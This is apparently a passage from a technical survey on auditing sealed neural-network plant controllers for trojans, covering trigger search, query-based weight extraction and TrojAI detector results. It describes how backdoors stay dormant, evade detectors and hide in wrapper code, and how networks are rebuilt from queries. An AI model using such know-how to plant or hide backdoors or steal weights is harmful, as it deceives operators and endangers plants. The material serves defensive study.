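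Suppose one random input in a million activates the payload. Plain random search needs about three million queries for 95% confidence. Importance splitting might start with 1,000 random inputs, score each by how close its output comes to the payload, and keep the top 100. It copies these until there are 1,000 again and makes small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that drops the score below the lowest of the 100 kept. Six selections of one in ten are enough to reach a one-in-a-million event. With 20 changes to each copy between selections, the search takes about 101,000 queries. Multiplying the six fractions also gives an estimate of the trigger probability, which no trigger search discussed so far provides.

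REStore works with raw scores, probabilities or labels. It recovers triggers and uses them to clean incoming pictures in real time, and Le Roux and colleagues report that it performs nearly as well as more complex defences of that kind. Cleaning inputs is a separate task from deciding whether to accept a model. According to *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), methods that judge individual inputs become much less accurate when the model contains no trojan.

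The best published results for a tester with only queries come from Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*. Their method searches for a trigger by simulated annealing. It changes the candidate at random and keeps improvements, but early on it also keeps some changes for the worse, which helps it escape dead ends. For each of 32 clean pictures it calculates δ, the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and averages

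1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where λ now controls the smoothing. This score rises before any label changes, so the search can follow small improvements. Ten thousand changes tested on 32 pictures take 320,000 queries per class, or 3.2 million for ten classes. That is about a minute per class, or less, on one graphics card.

On models from a public trojan-detection competition, DeBackdoor's ROC-AUC was 1.0 for every combination of trigger and image dataset except square patches on handwritten digits, where it was 0.9. It beat MNTD, AEVA, B3D and all 39 competition entries. Popovic and colleagues also tested two attacks built to resist detection. WaNet warps each image slightly, and LIRA adds faint noise tailored to each image. DeBackdoor separated trojaned models from clean ones perfectly on both. On WaNet, AEVA was close to guessing, as was B3D except on handwritten digits. The results from 2021 are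 therefore out of date even for classifiers.

DeBackdoor needs a rough description of the kind of trigger to look for. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which can miss an attack until someone adds a description of that attack. They tested it only on images and leave text, speech and other data to future work.

A newer detector, HTell, caught 99% of more than 6,000 trojaned classifiers and raised false alarms on about 2% of clean ones, according to *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). But an operator who can reach only a controller's inputs and outputs cannot use it, because it feeds random numbers directly into the network's last block.

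### What changes when the model is a controller

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) found in *TrojDRL* that the trojan defences then available for classifiers were not effective on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Nobody appears to have published a test of MNTD, DeepInspect, B3D, AEVA, REStore or DeBackdoor on a controller with continuous outputs, so how far they would carry over can only be inferred from how they work.

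The search over target classes doesn't carry over to controllers. If an operator divided a valve's travel into ten bands and looked for the smallest change in the readings that moves the command into each one, the search would find ordinary control action, such as a drain valve opening when the level rises, as it should. DeBackdoor had a mild form of this problem with handwritten digits, where a patch of 10 by 10 pixels can redraw the digit and make a clean model look trojaned. Comparing the bands with each other wouldn't help much, because a sound controller also reaches some commands more easily than others.

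For a controller, a trigger might be better defined as a set of sensor values that overrides the other readings. The tester would fix, say, four sensors at candidate values, draw the other eight at random 32 times, and check whether the command always stays in the same narrow band. Some overrides are legitimate, such as closing a feed valve at high pressure, so an engineer would have to explain each override the test finds.

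There are 495 ways to choose four sensors from twelve. With twenty possible values per sensor, that gives 79 million candidate triggers, and testing each one 32 times would take 2.5 billion queries, or 29 days at 1,000 a second. Simulated annealing with DeBackdoor's budget of 320,000 queries would take about five minutes at the same rate, but it needs leakage, meaning that some candidates other than the exact trigger must also raise the score. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that annealing finds the best trigger given enough steps, but if the score is flat everywhere except at the trigger, it can take as many steps as trying every candidate. The hard-coded triggers that defeated PolicyCleanse would cause the same problem here.

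A controller's outputs are continuous, so a valve command can shift slightly when a reading does, and the tester doesn't need AEVA's query-heavy work with labels. But a single command holds less information than a list of probabilities. Ten queries to a ten-class classifier return 100 numbers. An operator would need 100 queries to get as many from a controller with one valve, but that is still a trivial number of queries.

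The small number of inputs is especially a problem for AEVA. Its peak appears because the trigger occupies a tiny part of the picture, and the method fails when the trigger covers about 5% of it. On a controller with twelve sensors, a trigger on just one sensor occupies 8% of the inputs. B3D's preference for small triggers is much less useful for the same reason. DeBackdoor would need new trigger descriptions that make sense in a plant, such as a narrow band on a few sensors, an offset on all of them, or a ramp over ten minutes.

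Time is harder to deal with, because all these detectors give the model one input and read the payload from one answer, which is not enough for a controller with memory. Importance splitting adapts best, because it only needs a score and a way to make small changes. The tester could score whole rollouts by the smallest pressure margin, keep the worst tenth, and restart copies of them from saved states with slightly different disturbances. This resembles the tree search over rollouts, but it also estimates how often the tester's own disturbances would cause the failure. It too would miss a trigger without leakage.

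### Training one's own reference models

MNTD looks the most promising for an operator with a simulator, who can train clean and trojaned controllers for the same process. It also has the test result closest to plant data, because one of its tasks used physical measurements over time. In that task, Xu and colleagues' classifiers distinguished homes from businesses by their electricity consumption over several weeks. One kind of trigger replaced one to five consecutive hours of readings, and another blended a faint pattern into the whole series. MNTD detected the trojaned classifiers with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 for the first kind and almost 1.00 for the second. However, these models were binary classifiers, not controllers.

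Software for producing the trojaned half already exists. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an open-source tool whose examples include an agent for the video game Boxing. The agent's input is the clock, the scores and the players' positions over four time steps, which is much more like a controller's input than pixels are. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) adds four environments for training agents with in-distribution triggers.

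Training would take the most time. If one controller takes two hours to train, 4,096 of them take 341 days on one machine, or about three and a half days on a hundred. Xu and colleagues got good results with 256 reference models, which would take 21 days on one machine or five hours on a hundred. Somebody also has to check that each trojan works and that each clean controller runs the simulated plant acceptably.

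Tuning the queries should be manageable even for a controller with memory. The operator could replace each picture with a scripted sequence of sensor readings. Ten sequences of 100 time steps on twelve sensors contain 12,000 numbers, fewer than half the 30,720 in the ten small colour pictures that MNTD tuned. With scripted sequences, the operator also doesn't need to compute gradients through the plant simulator. But the sequences may contain readings that no plant would produce. If the vendor's software rejects those readings and switches to a fallback mode, the operator will learn nothing about the network from the responses.

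The reference models would also differ from the vendor's controller in ways the operator can't see. Xu and colleagues measured what such mismatches cost on pictures:

| How the reference models compare with the suspect | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, same source of data (digits) | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Same architecture, other source of data (digits) | 0.988 to 0.996 |
| Same architecture, same source of data (photographs) | 0.92 to 0.95 |
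| Same architecture, other source of data (photographs) | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Architecture absent from the reference models (cats and dogs) | 0.81 to 0.90 |

The last row comes from a different task with far fewer reference models, so the architecture may not account for the whole drop.

A fall in ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.85 reduces the share of trojaned controllers that the detector catches from about 85% to 43%. This assumes that the scores of clean and trojaned models follow two normal distributions with equal spread, and that the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of clean controllers. If 1% of controllers contain trojans, a pass from the weaker detector lowers the probability that a controller is trojaned from 1% to 0.6%, and an alarm raises it to only 8%.

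The mismatch is probably worse for controllers than for classifiers. Good classifiers give nearly the same answers to ordinary pictures because the pictures have correct labels, but good controllers can differ in ordinary conditions. A vendor that gave more weight to saving steam, for example, may have produced a controller that holds a valve 3% lower than the operator's versions in every condition. The stopping trojan in the simulated robot that Younesi and colleagues tested changed the wheel speeds by only about 1% outside its trigger zone. A second network trained on the operator's controllers could therefore easily learn to flag a different training objective instead of a trojan.

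The operator can reduce this risk by training the reference models with several algorithms, architectures and reward weightings, and by asking the vendor for at least the training objective and the sampling interval. To estimate accuracy fairly, the operator can train the detector on all but one family of controllers and test it on the omitted family. However, the more the clean controllers differ from each other, the larger the leakage has to be to stand out.

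The trojaned reference models have a similar weakness, since the operator has to invent their triggers. On images, MNTD was good at detecting trojans whose trigger shapes it hadn't seen in training, and trojans that an attacker had put directly into the weights. It did worse in the competition, where the attackers had started from clean models and trained the trojaned ones to be statistically indistinguishable from them. Popovic and colleagues attribute this to the gap between MNTD's synthetic trojans and the real ones. A vendor could disguise a trojaned controller in the same way. Tuned queries, like any others, can't reveal a trojan that has no leakage unless one of them happens to activate it.

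Xu and colleagues tried using only clean reference models, which avoids having to imagine triggers. The ROC-AUC on the smart-meter data was still 0.94 for the replaced hours and almost 1.00 for the blended pattern. On handwritten digits it was 0.62 or lower for the same two kinds of trigger, but 0.97 for trojans that turn each digit into the next one. On movie reviews the method did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues had no explanation for the difference, so an operator could not know in advance which result to expect.

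### The nearest attempt on control policies

*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of a trained detector to agents that act in an environment. It uses the reinforcement learning benchmarks from the TrojAI programme and reports reliable detection even in new environments and with modified architectures, which is the kind of transfer an operator would need.

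As Reese and colleagues describe it, the detector collects a set of clean states and calculates the Jacobian at each one, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. The usual way of calculating Jacobians requires the weights, so the detector does not use queries alone. It also records the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread across the actions. A second network, trained on agents known to be clean or trojaned, then classifies the whole collection, regardless of the order of the states. Reese and colleagues reason that a trojan distorts how the agent values states, and that this distortion shows up even without the trigger.

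*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs triggers in trained policies by optimisation, without any prior knowledge of the attack. It also removes the trojan, but an operator with a sealed file can't do this because it means changing the policy.

An operator could estimate a controller's Jacobian, the slopes of its command with respect to each sensor reading, from queries, although nobody appears to have tried this as a trojan test. With twelve sensors, the operator would raise and lower each reading by 1% of its range and record the command, which takes 24 queries per state. At 1,000 queries a second, testing 1,000 states would take 24 seconds. A small colour picture would need 6,144 queries. If the command moves in steps of 0.024% of valve travel, rounding adds an error of at most about 0.012 to each slope, which is small compared with a slope of 1.

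Such a test would still lack part of what the original detector used. A controller that outputs one valve position has no action probabilities, so there is no entropy to measure. The informative slopes may be those of the agent's internal estimate of how good a state is, which a finished controller may not output. The tester would also have to return a controller with memory to the same internal state before each of the 24 queries. The second network would again need reference models, and it could again flag the vendor's training choices as a trojan.

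## Rebuilding the controller's network from its answers

If the controller is a network of ReLU units, which pass on only positive inputs, the slopes of its command can reveal its weights. The operator would then have a copy of the network and could use detectors that need the weights. The number of queries depends on the size of the network, not on how rare the trigger is, so in principle this method avoids the enormous searches that rare triggers require.

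Cryptographers developed the technique to show how a customer could steal a model. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) compares a network's weights to a cipher's secret key. Networks are designed to be accurate and, unlike ciphers, are not designed to resist an attacker who chooses the queries. Plant controllers look like convenient targets because they have few inputs and numerical outputs.

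### Two neurons, found by their kinks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As one reading changes, the command follows a straight line until some neuron's input crosses zero and the neuron switches on or off. The slope then changes abruptly, leaving a kink.

Suppose a controller reads two sensors, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes a valve command as

*u* = 0.1 + 0.3 · ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) + 0.2 · ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.1)

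The operator knows that there are two neurons but knows none of the numbers. The recovery has four steps:

1. Find the kinks. The operator holds *x*₂ at 0.4 and measures the slope at both ends of *x*₁'s range, which gives 0 and 0.8. If there were only one kink, the two straight lines would meet there, at *x*₁ = 0.4 with a command of 0.1. The actual command at that point is 0.16, so there must be more kinks. The operator splits the range at 0.5 and repeats the calculation on each half. The lines now meet at 0.3 and 0.7, and the commands there match the predictions.
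2. Read off the weights. At *x*₁ = 0.3, the slope for *x*₁ rises by 0.6 and the slope for *x*₂ by 0.3. Only one neuron switches there, so its weights must be in the ratio 2 to 1. Its input is zero at the kink, where 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, so its constant term is −1. At *x*₁ = 0.7 the changes are 0.2 and −0.4, which gives weights of 1 and −2 and a constant of 0.1.
3. Work out the directions. A neuron that switches on as *x*₁ rises can produce the same kink as one that switches off. To the left of both kinks the command doesn't respond to either sensor, and with these weights that is possible only if both neurons are off.
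4. Solve for the output layer. The constant and the two output weights are still unknown, and three of the commands already recorded are enough to calculate them.

The operator can't tell whether a neuron's input weights are 2 and 1 or 4 and 2, but this doesn't matter, because halving its output weight offsets the doubling and gives the same controller.

In a deeper network, the operator recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs for any set of readings, and treats those outputs as the inputs of a smaller network. Repeating this recovers the rest one layer at a time. Later layers are harder to recover because the operator can't set their inputs directly. Each kink also reveals only the weights from neurons that are on in the previous layer, so the operator has to combine partial results from several kinks of the same neuron.

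### Queries, sizes and accuracy

Carlini and colleagues recovered networks of several shapes, including these:

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Weights | Queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | 1 minute | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40 | 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 4 minutes | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80 | 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 6 minutes | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
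| 784 | 128 | 100,480 | 3 million | 49 minutes | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

For comparison, random queries would need 2.4 years at the same speed to hit the eight-sensor trigger described earlier.

The Carlini method assumes the tester knows the architecture, can send any input, and receives full outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. In the general case, it must also try every combination of neuron directions in a layer. This is manageable for a layer of 20 neurons, which has about a million combinations, but not for a layer of 64.

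Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed this obstacle. They make a small change to the network's input that strongly affects one neuron's input and barely affects the others. The change reaches the output only if that neuron is on. On an image classifier with eight layers of 256 neurons, they found all 2,048 directions in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

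Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment started from weights already known apart from their signs. They found that earlier methods could not recover weights beyond the third hidden layer, and extended the recovery to eight layers. One of their networks had 784 inputs and eight neurons in each layer. The full recovery took about 297 million queries, which would take 3.4 days at 1,000 a second. It recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing ones affect it on a quarter of the input space. On the other three quarters, the copy's output was within 0.003% of the original's. With 16 neurons per layer, the recovery stopped at the seventh layer.

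Few controllers need eight layers, so a wide layer fed by few sensors is a more likely difficulty. For example, a controller might have twelve sensors and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with half the neurons in each layer on at any time. Near any one kink, the twelve sensors can change the first layer's outputs in only twelve independent ways. A kink in the second layer therefore gives twelve equations for 32 unknown weights, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom.

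Liu and colleagues solve this problem by combining pairs of kinks that belong to the same neuron. Their test for whether two kinks belong together needs more than 1 + 20 + 20 = 41 first-layer neurons that are on at both, but only 32 are on at either, so the test would usually fail on this controller. Combining three kinks at a time might work, though Liu and colleagues say it would slow the method considerably. Narrower layers are easier to recover. Carlini and colleagues recovered a network with ten inputs and two layers of 20 neurons in about 140,000 queries.

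### Several outputs, rounded outputs and alarms

Many controllers have more than one output, such as two valves and a pump, so the operator gets several measurements of each neuron without extra queries. When a neuron switches, the slopes of every output change in proportion to that neuron's input weights. If a second output gave the first neuron in the example twice the output weight, that output's slopes would change by 1.2 and 0.6, still a ratio of 2 to 1.

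*Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer. Once a kink was located, measuring the neuron took 1,570 queries, compared with 6,268 for the single-output method. Most of those queries measure the slope for each input on both sides of the kink, so a controller with twelve sensors would need about 26 for each neuron.

The gain in accuracy depended on the network's numerical precision. In 64-bit arithmetic, both methods were almost exact. In 32-bit arithmetic, the typical error on trained networks fell from 0.004 to 0.0008, with each neuron's weight vector scaled to length 1. In 16-bit arithmetic, the errors were about 0.2 for both methods, and only 1% to 2% of the attempted kinks were usable. Whether the technique works could therefore depend on the precision the vendor's hardware uses.

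Rounded outputs cause similar trouble, because they hide small changes in the command. With a 12-bit command, a slope measured over 1% of a sensor's range can be wrong by 0.024, but over 30% of the range the error is at most 0.0008. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes how attackers used longer intervals to get around rounding. The paper also reports breaking TrainToDefend, a way of training networks to resist weight recovery, so a vendor can't rely on rounding or TrainToDefend to protect its design.

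But the longer interval must not cross a kink. With a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, a line across the range can meet up to 64 kinks, so the average gap between them could be as small as about 1.5% of the range. When Abad and colleagues lengthened their intervals in 32-bit arithmetic, about half of the intervals that passed their check contained an undetected kink.

An operator who can send readings with more digits than the command has can also search for the exact readings at which the rounded command changes. If the command steps from 50.0% to 50.1% at a reading of 0.4312, and to 50.2% at 0.4332, it has risen by 0.001 while the reading rose by 0.002. The slope is therefore 0.5, and the rounding adds no error.

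A trip signal or an alarm returns only yes or no, at most one bit per query. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, show that a single neuron that is almost always on can prevent recovery of the network from such outputs. Ignoring the neuron causes errors in later layers, and the number of queries needed to observe it switching can grow exponentially with depth. They instead infer the neuron's effect from kinks in the next layer.

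In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) rebuilt classifiers from labels and the originals' internal values. The copies of two small artificial networks agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of test inputs, but the copies of two image classifiers agreed on only 56% and 58%. Biswas and colleagues also stress that agreement on test inputs doesn't prove the weights are right. An operator should therefore work from the valve command rather than the alarm wherever possible.

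### Neurons that never switch

The main objection to using weight recovery against trojans is that it finds only the parts of a network that affect the output on the inputs the tester tries. Liu and colleagues do not try to recover neurons that stay off throughout the probed region, writing that such a neuron can "safely be ignored". This is reasonable for someone copying a model, since the copy works without those neurons. But a dormant trojan may consist of such neurons, in which case an operator who recovers everything else has a copy of the controller without the trojan.

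A search line can pass through the trigger region without revealing it. In the two-neuron example, the operator queried the controller near *x*₁ = 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. A trojan that opened the valve fully between 0.10 and 0.12 would not have changed any of these measurements. The search treats a stretch as having no other kinks if the slopes and one predicted command agree, so it misses a narrow bump where the slope changes and then changes back.

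An operator who recovers only 57 of 64 hidden neurons has no reason to suspect a trojan from the count alone. In the clean eight-layer network with 784 inputs, seven of the 64 hidden neurons never switched anywhere in the region that Liu and colleagues probed. Canales-Martínez and colleagues also found neurons that were always off in their trained networks.

Recovering all 64 neurons and every weight between them would be much stronger evidence. Nothing in the network could then be dormant, and the copy would contain any trojan in the original. But the operator would be relying on the vendor for the neuron count, which a dishonest vendor could understate.

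A neuron's layer also affects how hard it is to find. A first-layer neuron switches along a flat boundary that extends indefinitely, so even one that is active only in a remote corner of the normal operating range is active across a large part of a much larger space. Liu and colleagues searched inputs from −1,000 to 1,000 so that most neurons would switch. If the vendor's software doesn't clip the readings first, an operator who can send readings that far outside the normal range could find a first-layer neuron that no realistic reading would activate.

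A neuron in a later layer may be active only in a small, closed region of the input space, in which case out-of-range readings don't help to find it. The first-layer neurons that feed only into it are hidden too. They may switch on and off often, but a switch that doesn't affect later layers may not be visible, as Biswas and colleagues note for label-only outputs.

### When the trojan shares the controller's neurons

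The objection fails if the trojan uses neurons that also switch during normal operation, because the operator can work out their weights from their kinks. If the operator recovers all the weights involved, the copy will respond to the trigger as the original does, even though the operator never sent the trigger. The operator can then search the copy offline for the trigger, with as many queries as computing power allows.

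Poisoned training may well produce trojans of this kind, because it adjusts all the weights together and nothing in particular pushes it to set some neurons aside. The trojans in the rollout experiments often responded to sequences that only resembled their triggers, which also suggests they weren't confined to an isolated part of the network. This is an inference, since there seems to be no published attempt to recover the weights of a trojaned controller. An attacker who edits the weights directly can keep the trojan's neurons separate, and one who controls the training might be able to encourage them to form separately.

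Liu and colleagues describe "unreachable" weights. Such a weight connects two neurons that both switch in the probed region, but it never affects any of the kinks the method can use. In the eight-layer network, a single unreachable weight affected 11% of inputs. A copy could therefore contain all of a trojan's neurons but lack a connection that the payload needs.

An operator could still use an incomplete copy by running it alongside the controller on the same readings and raising an alarm whenever the two commands differ by more than the copy's known error. A dormant trojan would set off the alarm as soon as its payload changed the command. If the error is one part in a million, the alarm could be far more sensitive than one based on the controller's statistically normal behaviour. If the licence allows it, the operator could even replace the controller with the copy, which lacks the dormant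 neurons. Neither measure helps against a trojan that shares the controller's neurons, because the copy would contain it too.

### Filters, memory and code in real equipment

The published experiments send inputs directly to a network and read its raw output. Plant equipment usually adds other processing between the tester and the network, and each step makes the network harder to recover.

Output filters smooth the command over time. If a filter closes 5% of the remaining gap at each time step, the operator has to hold a reading for about 160 time steps before the output settles to within one increment of a 12-bit command. A test of 230,000 queries would then take ten hours instead of four minutes. An operator who knows the filter's formula can calculate the unfiltered command from two successive outputs, but this can magnify rounding errors 39-fold. A limit on how fast the command may move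 also makes the operator wait at each query. A limit on the command itself is worse, because the operator cannot measure the network's slope while a valve command is held at 100%.

Input signals have limited resolution as well. An operator with access to the controller only through 12-bit converters can locate a kink no more precisely than one part in 4,096 of a sensor's range. Running the vendor's compiled file in a simulator avoids this limit if the file accepts ordinary floating-point numbers.

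Memory is a minor problem if it is only a list of recent readings. Twelve sensors with ten past values each make 120 inputs, and the method works on them like any others. A network that feeds its internal state back into itself is much harder to rebuild. If the operator restores the same state before every query, the state acts as a constant, and the operator can recover how the command depends on the current readings. To learn how the state changes over time and affects the command, the operator has to repeat the work after many different histories. The published methods don't cover this case.

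Smooth activation functions have no kinks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say that their method doesn't work on functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and controllers trained by reinforcement learning often use a similar curve called tanh. The kernel method that Yokogawa's algorithm appears to use may also be smooth. But *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) shows that curvature can replace kinks for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. With outputs rounded to four decimal places, making the measuring steps thirty times as long raised the method's score for matching the true weights from 0.33 to 0.92. The experiment had direct access to one block of a language-model architecture, so its conditions were quite different from those of a sealed controller.

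A smooth network can hide a dormant neuron in practice, although in theory it can't do so completely because a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero. With an input of −40, a sigmoid outputs about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which 64-bit arithmetic loses when adding it to a command near 1.

The code around the network matters most if the operator distrusts the vendor. Scaling the readings doesn't interfere with the recovery, which absorbs the scaling into the first layer's weights. Clipping a reading, or choosing the lower of two commands, creates kinks that look like extra neurons. A trojan written as a condition in that code isn't in the network, so the operator could recover every weight correctly and still miss it. If a query triggers such a condition, the command may jump. A ReLU network's output can change very steeply but can't jump, so a true jump would show that something other than the network had set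 the command.

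## What detectors achieved when they were given the weights

Rebuilding a controller's network from its outputs takes a lot of work and can leave out the neurons that hold the trojan. An operator who gets the weights from the vendor avoids both problems. The best evidence on how much the weights help comes from the TrojAI programme, which gave its detectors complete networks, including some that control simulated agents.

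### Hidden models and labelled examples

TrojAI was a series of contests, each built around one task. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the programme's testers trained a batch of models, put trojans in roughly half, and divided the batch into three sets. They published one set, with each model labelled clean or trojaned, for the competing teams to learn from, and kept the other two secret. Each team packaged its detector as a program, which the US standards agency NIST ran offline on the secret models. NIST recorded the probability the detector gave that each model contained a trojan.

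The teams could not examine the test models by hand. Otherwise they were in much the same position as an operator who has obtained the weights, because they had to judge a finished network that someone else had trained.

Three of the rounds on trained agents gave these results:

| Round | Labelled examples | Hidden test models | Detectors in the average | Mean ROC-AUC | Best team's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
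| Randomized Lava World | 222 | 296 | 19 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Colorful Memory | 48 | 48 | 17 | 0.947 | 0.981 |
| Safety Gymnasium | 80 | 80 | 8 | 0.950 | 0.999 |

In the grid game Randomized Lava World, a cross of lava squares activates the trojan. In the corridor task Colorful Memory, the agent has to remember an object. The trigger is a pattern of wall colours that the agent can no longer see when it reaches the end of the corridor, so a trojaned agent has to remember both the object and the trigger.

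Safety Gymnasium is the closest of the three to a plant controller because its inputs and outputs are continuous. A simulated vehicle drives its left and right wheels separately to reach a green target without hitting a red obstacle. It senses the direction and distance of the objects around it, including bystanders that normally wander at random and never block its way. The trigger is a formation in which the bystanders hold fixed positions relative to the vehicle, such as flanking or tailing it. When a trojaned vehicle senses this formation, it heads for the obstacle. No single reading is out of range, so an alarm on individual sensors would not catch the trigger.

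### Well-trained policies were harder to classify

The eight Safety Gymnasium detectors produced 640 verdicts on the 80 models. They were right about 94% of the time on models with a success rate below 0.985 in one test environment, but about 84% of the time on models that did better. In a second environment the gap was smaller, 92% against 87%. In Colorful Memory, detectors were also more accurate on the lower-scoring agents, classifying 95% of them correctly against 85% of the higher-scoring ones, although the lower group had only eight models.

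The Safety Gymnasium gap is less certain than 640 verdicts would suggest, because they cover only 43 models below the performance line and 37 above it. The eight detectors may well have made mistakes on the same models. If detectors really are less accurate on better-performing controllers, that is a problem for operators, because vendors sell the controllers that perform best. Network shape mattered about as much as performance, with 84% accuracy on the deeper networks and 95% on the shallower ones.

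### A detector that reads only the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of a trojan in the network's parameters without running the network. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, asked whether a simple weighted sum of a model's parameters could separate clean models from trojaned ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Write out each example model's weights as one long list, in the same order for every model. If all the models grew from one starting network, subtract that network's weights. Rescale each block of weights, such as one layer's, by its standard deviation.
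2. Test how well each block separates the clean examples from the trojaned ones by itself, and keep the best 25 blocks. Otherwise a huge, uninformative block could crowd out a small, informative one.
3. Score every single weight in those blocks by |AUC − 0.5|, where AUC is the ROC-AUC of a detector that looks at that weight alone. Keep the 1,000 weights with the highest scores. A weight that is larger in the trojaned model in nine out of ten pairs scores 0.4, and so does one that is smaller in nine out of ten.
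4. Fit a logistic regression to the weights that remain. It gives each weight *x*ₖ a coefficient *c*ₖ and calculates

P(trojan) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b* + Σₖ *c*ₖ*x*ₖ)))

The method scored 1.00 on an earlier, simpler Lava World round, in which the trigger rescaled every number in the agent's view. On Randomized Lava World it scored 0.89, while the best competing detector scored 1.00. Weight analysis is also fast. Another team's detector, which used summary statistics of the weights, had a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on Randomized Lava World and took about 17 minutes for the whole round.

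Hidden neurons have no natural order. Swapping the two neurons in the earlier valve example, along with their weights, gives the same controller but a different list of numbers. Huster and colleagues therefore also tried sorting the weights in each block by value, which loses their positions but makes the lists comparable. For image classifiers trained from random initial weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. On Randomized Lava World, it made almost no difference.

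Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned image classifiers have unusually large weights, as might be expected if a small trigger has to produce a strong response. The overall size of the weights was so similar in clean and trojaned models that a cut-off between them was right only half the time. A classifier trained on the size of each block of weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain information about the trojan, but finding it took labelled examples. An operator who receives only one controller's weights therefore has no simple rule to apply to them.

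### Why an operator would do worse

The averages in the table leave out weak detectors. Reese and colleagues included a detector only if its ROC-AUC was at least 0.85, its cross-entropy (a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes) was below 0.5, and it could process more than half of the models. The mean ROC-AUC therefore could not be below 0.85. This matters little to an operator who can pick a detector that did well. The small test sets add more uncertainty, since with 24 clean and 24 trojaned models, a ROC-AUC of 0.947 has a standard error of about 0.03.

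It matters much more that the labelled examples usually came from the same source as the test models, with the same architectures, training procedure and family of triggers. In one object-detection round, the testers deliberately made the two sets different, and the linear classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Only one team scored above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger instead of judging the weights. Several teams' detectors for one round of image classifiers also did poorly on the models from other rounds.

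Weight analysis may still detect a trojan when only the trigger is new. Huster and colleagues trained their detector on small clothing-image classifiers with one trigger and tested it on classifiers with another. With sorted weights, its ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. The most important training examples may be models that resemble the suspect model in everything except the trojan.

An operator has no labelled examples of the vendor's controllers and would have to train some. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50. Training these at two hours each would take about four days on one machine, compared with 21 days for the 256 reference models that gave good results with queries. The weights would also come with the exact architecture, which an operator limited to queries has to guess. But the operator's examples would still come from a different simulator,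 reward and training procedure than the vendor's, and the object-detection round shows that detectors can perform badly under such a mismatch.

One TrojAI method can work without labelled examples. It adds up the weights leading to each output in a classifier's last layer and checks whether one total is an outlier, because a trojan that sends every triggered input to one class tends to build up positive weights leading to that class. A controller that operates a single valve has only one total, so the method has nothing to compare it with.

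Network size is less of a worry. Weight analysis gets worse as models grow, but a plant controller is likely to be small, like the Safety Gymnasium networks, whose files averaged about one megabyte. Spare capacity may matter more than size. Huster and colleagues suggest that a network much larger than its task requires has room to hide a trojan, and they recommend using models no bigger than necessary. An operator could write this limit into a specification without knowing anything about trojans.

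The attacks in these rounds were also fairly mild. The testers planted the agents' trojans by ordinary poisoned training and wanted them to work reliably. Detectors can do worse on trojans that work only some of the time. Four teams had perfect scores in a round on language models, but on 12 models with less reliable trojans, the worst of the four scored roughly at chance. In a question-answering round, however, less reliable trojans lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who knows the detector can also adjust the weights to evade it, and some trojans provably stay hidden even from someone who reads every weight.

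Suppose an operator nevertheless achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.95. If the scores follow normal distributions as before and 5% of clean controllers raise a false alarm, the detector catches about 75% of trojaned ones. If 1% of controllers contain trojans, a pass lowers the probability of a trojan from 1% to about 0.26%, and an alarm raises it to 13%, which would justify examining the controller further but not accusing the vendor.

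The TrojAI scores also don't measure exactly how much the weights add, because the programme did not run a separate contest in which detectors could only query the same agents. Xu and colleagues' ten-query method averaged 0.97 on its own test models, which is higher than the mean in two of these three rounds. The tasks and trojans were different, so this doesn't show that queries are as good as weights. But labelled examples from the right source clearly account for much of the success in both cases.

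### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors of AI systems in general need more than query access. An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss failures that ordinary test sets don't cover, including trojans. They also can't test parts of the system separately, such as the model without its output filter. And a developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

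They distinguish white-box access, which includes the weights and the ability to retrain the model, from what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the code, data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, where auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. That would be enough for the linear classifier, which only needs to read the weights.

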